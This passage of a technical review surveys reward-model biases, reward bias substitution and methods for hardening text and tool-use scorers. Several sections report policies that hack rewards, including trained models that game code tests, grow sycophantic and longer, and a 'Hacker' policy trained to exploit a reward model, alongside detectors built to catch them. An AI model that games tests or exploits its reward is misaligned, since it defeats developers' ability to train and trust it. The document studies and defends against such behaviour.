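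However, if the audit plans are sampled from the starting policy, the auditor can estimate what training would produce by weighting each plan by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. For the agent in the harmful-substitution row, weights of 4 and 2 give the 67% and 33% without any training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours plans that the starting policy rarely produces, since the sample will contain few or none of them.

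Accuracy is also unaffected by the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the first example leaves the ranking unchanged, but the weights become 16 and 4, and the share of correct plans after training rises from 67% to 80%. A correction that shrinks or stretches the scores can therefore affect training even if accuracy stays the same. GRPO's usual division by the spread of scores largely avoids this problem.

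### What the trained policies' plans add

The matching positive theorem says that the auditor can identify the outcome with data from both trained policies as well as the audit set. The rule is to calculate $\Delta J$ and every $\Delta_j$, then look up the result in the table of outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem's main use is to specify which data to collect. It has these conditions:

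- Scores, true rewards and features must be bounded on the starting policy's responses and have finite variance on the audit data.
- No measured feature may be redundant, meaning that the others determine it exactly through a weighted sum.
- Each feature must be able to change while the others stay fixed. The number of calls and the number of different tools break this condition, since a plan with one call can't use two tools.
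- The auditor must know which features are spurious and be able to measure the true reward.

The last condition is the hardest to meet for text answers, because the developer often lacks a measure of true quality. Sampling error also keeps measured averages from matching exactly, so the auditor has to set a margin for each difference, and checking many features makes a false finding of substitution more likely. A clean result covers only the features on the auditor's list.

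Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the theorem by using the corrected scorer for best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They suggest tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

### Experiments with text answers

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model for text. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of response and ran each setting with four random seeds.

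| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on open questions | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Before training, the model's accuracy on open questions was 56% and its stated confidence was 81%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty barely changed either figure, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

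Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new cue, but the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase. Without the four-point rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the rise in confidence, or whether the penalised models refused more questions, which would also lower accuracy. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is wide, from 29% to 52%.

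A second experiment tested two published length corrections on five reward models for text. Three were Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI and one was an older OpenAssistant model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each request, and each reward model chose one.

The first correction fits a curve to scores and lengths and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this lowered the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same request. Within requests, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the models switched from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher. With the Allen Institute's model, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

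The other correction comes from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which shares three authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. The correlation within requests moved closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval. For four of them, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the answers chosen after the correction, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the fifth, the Allen Institute's model, the win rate was 46.2%.

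These results show the risk of choosing the wrong measure, but they don't illustrate the theorem, because an auditor could have found the problem by calculating the correlation within requests on a fixed set of answers. The experiment also tracked no cue other than length, so it can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

Substitution also requires spurious cues to be correlated, and there is some evidence that they are. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic answers, although it didn't clearly do so in the GRPO experiment.

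They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the authors' own retests. Twelve reported better results from the resulting policy but didn't track enough other cues. The other 13 didn't measure or isolate the effect on true reward. The published results are compatible with several outcomes, so this doesn't mean that the methods fail.

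### How far the theory applies to plans

All the experiments scored text answers, and the theory assumes one request and one response. A plan that the agent writes in full before calling any tool fits this description. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a rule-based reward.

Many agents read each tool's reply before choosing the next call. For these agents, the formula for the best policy no longer holds exactly, because training can change the agent's choices but not the tools' replies. The impossibility result still applies, since a one-turn task is a special case of a multi-turn task. The rule for identifying the outcome also still works if the auditor averages over complete runs, but the tools have to respond to whatever the trained agent does, because a fixed collection of old runs won't contain all those replies.

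Training over several turns can also change tool use for reasons unrelated to the scorer's biases. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can suppress tool calls when failed runs contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones. Agents tend to retry after an error, which makes failed runs longer and can give them more weight in training. A drop in tool calls after the scorer is corrected might therefore come partly from the training method, so it helps to compare the new policy with one trained the same way on the original scorer, as well as with the starting policy.

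A plan's true reward is often easier to measure than a text answer's, for example by running the plan on a test calendar. Deciding what counts as spurious is harder. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned longer and made fewer tool calls did better overall than agents that made frequent calls after little thought, and that over 70% of the first group's calls succeeded. In that setting, a low call count was a sign of good work. But *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether, which would be overcorrection.

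The penalty for unnecessary calls that Yang and colleagues tested could also overcorrect. They conclude that it removed the shortcuts "without sacrificing task performance", but without results on factual questions, we can't tell whether true reward fell there. The rate of Python calls would show whether the agents had replaced one needless tool with another.

### Finding the cue in the first place

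The theory assumes a known bias and a list of other cues to watch, but offers no way to find either. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) addresses this problem with an automated search and measures each bias with counterfactual pairs, much as Reber and colleagues do.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, the search covered the same Skywork model they used for GRPO. The model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that an LLM judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The search didn't measure stated confidence, the cue that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment. A developer who tracked only the features the search found would have missed that rise.

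Even with a complete list, an auditor can miss a change, because $\Delta_j$ compares only averages. Suppose an agent made one extra call in every plan before a correction, and afterward makes none in half of its plans and two in the other half. The average is still one, so the auditor would record no change.

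## Hardening methods tested on reward models for text

Researchers have tried to make reward models ignore spurious cues by changing the weights of the training examples, the examples themselves, the model's internal representation, or the final score. Most of this work concerns text answers. The methods differ mainly in how much the developer must know about the cue beforehand.

### Reweighting and retraining classifiers

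The general methods come from research on classifiers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of examples counts for little. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on their waterbird photographs, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid \text{group } g\big]$$

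The scorer from the earlier example can detect only which plan has more calls, and ordinary training leads it to score the longer plan 2.2 higher. At that gap, the loss is 0.11 when the longer plan is better and 2.30 when the shorter plan is better. Group DRO would reduce the gap to zero, so call count would no longer affect the score and both groups would have a loss of 0.69.

The objective alone may change little in a large network, because the network can fit every training example and bring even the worst group's training loss close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. Every training example needs a group label, so the developer has to identify the cue and measure it.

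*Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids most of this labelling. The developer trains a first model briefly, collects the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A first model that relies on a cue tends to misclassify examples where the cue is misleading, so the set of its errors, $E$, stands in for the small group. On four image and text tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. It needs group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings. In preference data, the first model would also fail on mislabelled pairs, and the second stage would give those pairs more weight.

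Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a classifier that relies on the background often still represents the bird well. They kept the network's features $h(x)$ and retrained only the weights $w$ of the last layer, on a small dataset $B$ with equally many examples from each group:

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \ell\big(w^\top h(x),\, y\big)$$

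This matched or beat more complicated methods at a much lower cost.

Retraining the last layer on held-out data can help even when that data isn't balanced. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the benefit came mainly from a better balance of groups in the held-out data. Its experiments did not support another explanation, that held-out data counteract the tendency of each class's features to bunch together late in training. Two later variants of the method also balance the groups implicitly. The developer therefore still has to know which groups to balance, or find a stand-in for them.

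### Rewrites that change quality, and pairs that should tie

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the features that make an answer good instead of the spurious ones. Suppose a dataset contains two answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and people preferred the first. Their method, CROME, then works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy and clarity.
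2. The same model rewrites answers to change one attribute at a time. A version of the better answer that credits the sky's colour to the ocean becomes the loser in a new pair with the original. A clearer version of the weaker answer becomes the winner in a pair with its original.
3. The developer attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg, and labels each of these pairs a tie.
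4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is unsure or wrong.
5. A new reward model learns from the original pairs and the remaining new ones.

With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

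where $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. The tie term is smallest when both answers get the same score. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would push the scores apart, but its explanation makes the aim clear.)

Neither answer about the sky addresses the question about boiling an egg, so a score difference under that question must come from something else, such as length or formatting. If clearer rewrites tend to be longer, training on the preference pairs alone would lead the model to reward length. Labeling the same rewritten answers as ties under the egg question counteracts this. A tie is the wrong label when one answer is dangerous and the other is harmless, because the dangerous answer is still worse even if both answer the wrong question.

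Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions. They used three base models and two kinds of reward model. The pairwise kind reads both answers together, and the Bradley-Terry kind scores each separately. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and kind | Standard | RRM | CROME |
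|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley-Terry | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

CROME's lead over RRM comes from the safety questions, where CROME scored 6 to 12 points higher, and from reasoning. CROME scored slightly lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons, and lower on the difficult chat questions in three.

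A second benchmark, reWordBench, applies 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. CROME's training included none of these changes. With Gemma-2-9B as a pairwise model, CROME did better on 21 of the 23. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment using a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the attributes and rewrites.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative loss |
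|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 26% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 22% |
| CROME with Gemma rewrites | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20% |

CROME leads RRM by 3.2 points on the altered inputs and by 2.6 points on the originals, so most of its advantage is higher general accuracy and only a little is lower sensitivity to the changes. Its lead on RewardBench was about twice as large with Gemini's rewrites (5.3 points), which suggests that some of the benefit comes from knowledge that the stronger model put into the training data.

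Every version trained with tie pairs beat a version trained only on the quality rewrites. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best result came from ties in which the language model rewrote the weaker answer to match the better one's content but kept the weaker answer's style.

In best-of-n selection, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice to the standard model's on 28% of prompts with four candidates and on 45% with 32. Srivastava and colleagues take such results as a sign of robustness to rare cues, which appear more often among many candidates. But ties also fell from 58% to 33%, and CROME won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, whether there were four candidates or 32. The main experiments use the reward model only to rank and select answers, not to train a policy.

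### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

Edited answers can also show how much an existing pair should count. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use fixed rules to remove Markdown, repetition or confident phrases from the preferred answer, or to shorten it. Automatic checks discard edits that change too many words and, for mathematics and code, any edit that loses a number. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and $m_k$ its lead after edit $k$ of $K$. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

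$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu f, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $f$ is the share of edits that put the rejected answer ahead and $\mu$ sets the penalty for such reversals. If the preferred answer leads by 1.2 points, and by 0.7 once a single edit has removed its Markdown, the pair gets half its normal weight. If the lead falls to 0.2, the pair gets the minimum of 0.1. The measure depends on the scale of the scores, so the same proportional change counts for more once training has widened the gaps.

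After a short period of ordinary training, the weights are recomputed at each step. Using weights computed before training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 66.4%, because the model had not yet learned the preferences that the edits were meant to test. Recomputing the weights at each step raised accuracy to 73.1%, and the extra scoring added about 12% overhead to training.

RM-Bench has a set of hard pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, so accuracy on them resembles worst-group accuracy. DynaCF raised this accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-8B, with almost no change on easy pairs. Qwen3-4B still does no better than chance on the hard pairs. On RewardBench 2, DynaCF raised overall accuracy by 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B and by 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B.

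Liu and colleagues also tried adding the edited answers to the training data as extra winners. This averaged 73.8% to 74.4% over three benchmarks, compared with 74.9% for using the edited answers only to set weights. The result doesn't contradict CROME, because CROME's rewrites change an answer's quality and these edits are meant to preserve it.

Each rule targets one cue, so the developer has to name the cues. The rules also edit only preferred answers, so they miss cues in rejected ones. All the tests measure benchmark accuracy, and none involves training a policy on the scores.

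### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

A developer who has no list of cues can search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with a method called REFORM. They begin with a policy that has learned to give good answers. At each step, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and steer it towards high scores.

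A generated answer counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair. Pathmanathan and Huang add these failures to the data with the correct label and retrain the reward model from scratch. They search only from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, since earlier work suggests that these pairs most influence what the model learns. On one conversation dataset, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for RRM. The increase equals two new pairs for each selected pair, as if the failure check had rejected no generated answers.

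The method's main weakness is that its labels may be wrong. Steering a good policy towards low scores could produce answers that really are bad and deserve those scores. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judge whether the generated answers were still good or bad as intended. Among good answers, their search found more valid failures than random edits or prompts that named particular attributes did. Among bad answers, it did about as well as these alternatives.

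The robustness tests used answers that had been made wordier, had harmful phrases repeated, or had harmful words misspelled or put in capitals. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for REFORM than for standard training or RRM, though capitals were an exception. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

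Pathmanathan and Huang also used the scores to train policies with DPO and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. These policies' answers were about as readable and varied as those of policies trained with the original reward model, and a Gemini judge rated them somewhat less harmful.

### Separating causes from cues inside the model

Instead of changing the data, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal summary $h$ of a request and answer. One part, $z_c$, should contain whatever determines quality. The other, $z_n$, should contain the rest, such as length. Their model, CausalRM, computes the score from $z_c$ alone. A decoder has to rebuild $h$ from both parts, so that neither stays empty. An adversary tries to predict the preferred answer from $z_n$, while the rest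 of the model learns to make that prediction fail:

$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K(z_c) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rebuild}} + \lambda_3 K(z_n) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the same loss for the adversary's predictions, and each $K$ limits how much information a part can hold.

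This objective may not remove spurious cues such as length. Length predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversary could use it, and the objective therefore discourages encoding it in $z_n$. But the decoder still needs length to rebuild $h$, which may push it into $z_c$, where it affects the score. The objective doesn't distinguish features that cause preferences from those that, like length, only predict them. The limit on $z_c$ discourages encoding length there, but it also restricts useful information.

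The experiments went better than one would expect from this argument. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones.

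| Reward model | Accuracy on the test with the phrase | Change from training and testing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 |

GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also reshape the representation. InfoRM already limits the information used to compute the score, which may account for much of CausalRM's robustness here. None of the four models was given any information about the phrase, so this is a fair test of a method that doesn't require a named cue.

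A second test provides weaker evidence. CausalRM's average score varied less across groups of answers of different lengths than the other models' averages. Longer answers may go with harder problems, so similar averages across lengths don't show that length has no effect on the score of a given answer.

Yang and colleagues trained dialogue policies with PPO and used Qwen3-Max to judge their answers. It preferred the CausalRM policy's answers in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12%, and rated the rest as ties.

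### Learning features that two domains share

A cue may work in one collection of data and fail in another. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use this to train a reward model with labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, the critic, which learns to give different average values to the two domains. The model then changes its internal representation to make those averages as close as possible, while the reward output learns the source preferences. For the representations $P_S$ and $P_T$ of the two domains, the combined objective is

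$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pref}}(\text{source}) + W(P_S, P_T), \qquad W(P_S, P_T) = \sup_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_S}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P_T}[f]$$

where $f$ ranges over functions that can't change too steeply. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another.

The odd-one-out test shows how DIAL can help with a shortcut. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the right choice is the odd one. If the source questions always have four fruits, choosing whatever isn't a fruit always works, but the same rule fails on questions with four vegetables. On new categories, a reward model trained only on the source questions often did about as well as random guessing (20% correct). DIAL generalised to the new categories without any labels from them. The test is small, with 100 questions and three training runs.

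Wu and Choudhury describe a case where their method would fail. Suppose the source questions have four fruits and a vegetable, and the target questions have four vegetables and a fruit. The model can match the two sets of representations and still choose whatever isn't a fruit, which is always wrong in the target. The critic has no labels, so it can't detect that the model has matched the wrong things. More varied target data would make it harder for the model to rely on this shortcut.

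On realistic data the gains were moderate. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring them from clean to noisy text. With only ten labelled pairs about safety, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. When transferring from short fragments to full student essays, the rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.51 to 0.56, far below the 0.86 that training on labelled essays achieved.

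In a PPO experiment, Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's newest answers as the target domain and adapted the reward model after each round. The policy had to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous and refuse harmful ones. It improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on new prompts. This procedure adjusts as the policy changes, which a fixed audit set does not, but the experiment did not track a particular spurious cue.

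### Removing a direction after training

A finished reward model can also be corrected without retraining. *One Bias After Another* does this with two sets of examples that differ in one feature, such as short and long correct solutions. The difference between their average internal activations, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. The correction removes that direction from the activation $h$ before the last layer computes the score:

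$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, this has the same effect as changing those weights to $w - \alpha(w^\top p)\,p$. The method therefore closely resembles last-layer retraining, but needs only two averages instead of a training run. It works well only if the cue's direction contains little information about quality.

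The paper tested the same five reward models as the best-of-n experiment described earlier. To measure the effect of length, it compared a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one more than twice as long, at about 477 words. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
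|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The OpenAssistant model's 83.7% came from its preference for length, since it could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. The four newer models often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for length, and may have gone too far. The correction helped three of the newer models substantially, but the small gain for the fourth was not statistically significant.

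Removing a direction found on mathematics problems can have a different effect on other kinds of questions. On the varied questions of RewardBench 2, removing the direction lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for the OpenAssistant model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute's model. For best-of-n selection on general requests, the researchers built new directions from answers to such requests.

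The correction also reduced the effect of expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average before the correction, and by less than two points for every model after it. However, the correction also weakened the preference for the direct version of a correct answer, which is the right preference according to the paper. On mathematics questions that the Skywork Llama model had ranked correctly, this preference fell from 100% to 60%.

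The strength of the correction has to suit the model. The paper measured the correlation between a reward model preferring the label "high confidence" and getting the question right. For the Skywork Qwen 8B model, this correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength and vanished at 1.5 times full strength. For the Skywork Llama model, full strength reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13, so the correction had removed useful information along with the bias.

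All five models were more accurate when the correct option was in certain positions. The correction clearly reduced this effect in multiple-choice questions for only three of them.

Two biases were hard to remove. One was sycophancy, which the paper tested on questions that a model could rank correctly by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced helpful agreement. On one set of questions, the Skywork Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

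The other resistant bias concerns writing style. Each reward model's scores correlated with how typical a text was of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.37. This would matter when the correct and wrong tool calls in a pair come from different authors. However, the measurement doesn't control for quality. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, and that text may have been better.

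Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers tested the length correction in best-of-n selection, where average accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but they did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

### Training a second model to detect exploited rewards

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pits two models against each other and leaves the reward model unchanged. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores by any means. A small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward falls when the Auditor detects it, which pushes it toward new exploits.

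Some of the Hacker's answers are good, so the Auditor's training needs a way to select the bad ones. Beigi and colleagues give each answer the suspicion score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the Hacker's answer's score lead over the human-preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how closely the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer match in the direction they differ from the rejected one inside the reward model. If the rejected answer scores 0, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's answer 5, then $G$ is 1.5. With that $G$, suspicion is high at 1.2 if $C$ is 0.2, but only 0.15 if $C$ is 0.9.

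The trained Auditor then reduces the reward during ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$R' = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%. This works only if rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 raises it. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to set the scale first.

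The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82. This is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen genuine answer above a randomly chosen exploit, so chance is 0.5. But Beigi and colleagues also used the direction in $C$ to help select the training examples, so the Auditor might have learned only to recognise that direction. They tested this by changing how they selected exploits, and by building a test set in which genuine answers had low values of $C$ and exploits had high ones.

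| Detector | AUC, ordinary test | AUC when the direction misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The direction alone | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor, exploits selected by $C$ only | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Auditor, exploits selected by $G$ only | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor, exploits selected by both | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The full Auditor loses only 0.03 when the direction misleads, so it can't be relying mainly on that shortcut. Shuffling the directions before selecting exploits lowered the AUC to 0.66. Selecting exploits with task-specific checks gave 0.80, so selecting them with the suspicion score worked about as well as using real labels.

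Even with these controls, the Auditor could partly be detecting who wrote the text, because the genuine examples are preferred answers from the dataset while the exploits come from the Hacker. Good answers written by the Hacker would be a useful control. The paper also reports error rates of 4% to 9% for the Auditor's decisions. Those rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 in each task, so they presumably come from an easier set of answers.

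Training a policy provides better evidence. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO. The fourth column gives results when the developers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers instead of using the Auditor.

| Measure | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
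| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summary | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced exploits while preserving helpfulness, so it very likely recognised more than authorship, which alone would have led it to penalise all of the policy's answers alike. However, the policy still gamed code tests far more often than before PPO. The Auditor also stays fixed while the policy trains, so with longer training the policy might learn exploits that the Auditor misses.

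Detection transferred between sycophancy and length with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but between code and the other two tasks the AUCs were only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor trained on conversational exploits may therefore not reliably detect exploits in code.

### Must the developer name the cue?

| Method | Must the cue be named? | What else the method needs | Test with a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
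| Group DRO | Yes, for every example | Regularisation | None, tested on classifiers |
| Just Train Twice | Only for tuning | A first model that fails where the cue does | None, tested on classifiers |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes, to balance the data | Features that represent quality | None, tested on classifiers |
| CROME | No | A list of quality attributes and a model to rewrite answers | None in the main experiments |
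| DynaCF | Yes, through the editing rules | Edits that preserve quality | None |
| REFORM | No | Policies that write reliably good and bad answers | PPO and DPO |
| CausalRM | No | Suitable weights for five loss terms | PPO |
| DIAL | No | Unlabelled data where the cue fails | PPO, without tracking a cue |
| Direction removal | Yes | Examples that differ in the cue | None |
| Adversarial auditing | No | Access to activations and checked good answers | PPO |

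Methods that don't require the developer to name a cue rely on other assumptions. CROME will miss a quality attribute that the language model leaves off its list, and DIAL can't remove a cue that works equally well in both domains. These assumptions may be easier to satisfy than the requirement to list every cue, but the developer has to check them for each new task.

The last column matters because pairwise accuracy can be a poor predictor of training results. Yang and colleagues used four reward models to train policies on mathematics problems. Before PPO, the policy solved an average of 66.9% of the problems in GSM8K and MATH.

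| Reward model | Its pairwise accuracy | Problems the policy solved after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the standard reward model in accuracy, but the policy trained with it solved a share of problems almost 20 points lower. During training, InfoRM's scores for the policy kept diverging from the share of correct answers. InfoRM was also the second most robust model in the planted-phrase test, although that test used dialogue. A benchmark gain for CROME, DynaCF or direction removal could therefore come with either a better policy or a much worse one.

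Even the tests with trained policies cover few cues. For each task, Beigi and colleagues measured task performance and one kind of exploit. Those measurements could have missed a policy's shift to a different cue, as in reward bias substitution.

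## Hardening methods tried on scorers of tool use

No published experiment appears to apply Group DRO, last-layer retraining, CROME, DynaCF, CausalRM or direction removal to a scorer of tool calls or trajectories, so it is unknown whether these methods work on actions. Literature searches found no action scorers trained on balanced groups or counterfactual data, or trained not to rely on surface cues. The papers that introduced CROME, DynaCF and CausalRM tested them only on text answers.

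To harden action scorers, developers have changed the training pairs, the judge's instructions or the evidence that the scorer receives. They have then mostly measured accuracy or task success, which doesn't show whether the scorer relies less on any particular cue.

### Random tool names in IBM's training data

Before asking eleven models to attempt the training tasks, Agarwal and colleagues replaced tool and parameter names with random strings and reordered the keys in each tool's schema. They took the idea from *Hammer* (2024), which introduced a family of small tool-calling models. *Hammer* reports that naming conventions often mislead such models and that masking function names during training reduces the effect. Agarwal and colleagues only wanted to keep the models from reciting memorised answers, whereas *Hammer* hardens a policy.

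The renaming may still have hardened the scorer as a side effect. If `update_event` appears as `qz_17` in the catalogue and in both plans, the scorer can't use the familiar name to predict which plan is better. But Agarwal and colleagues did not isolate this effect, because they trained no scorer on the same pairs with the original names. They also tested on public benchmarks whose tools have ordinary names. An experiment could isolate the effect by training two scorers that differ only in the renaming, then comparing how much their preferences shift when familiar names are replaced with unfamiliar ones.

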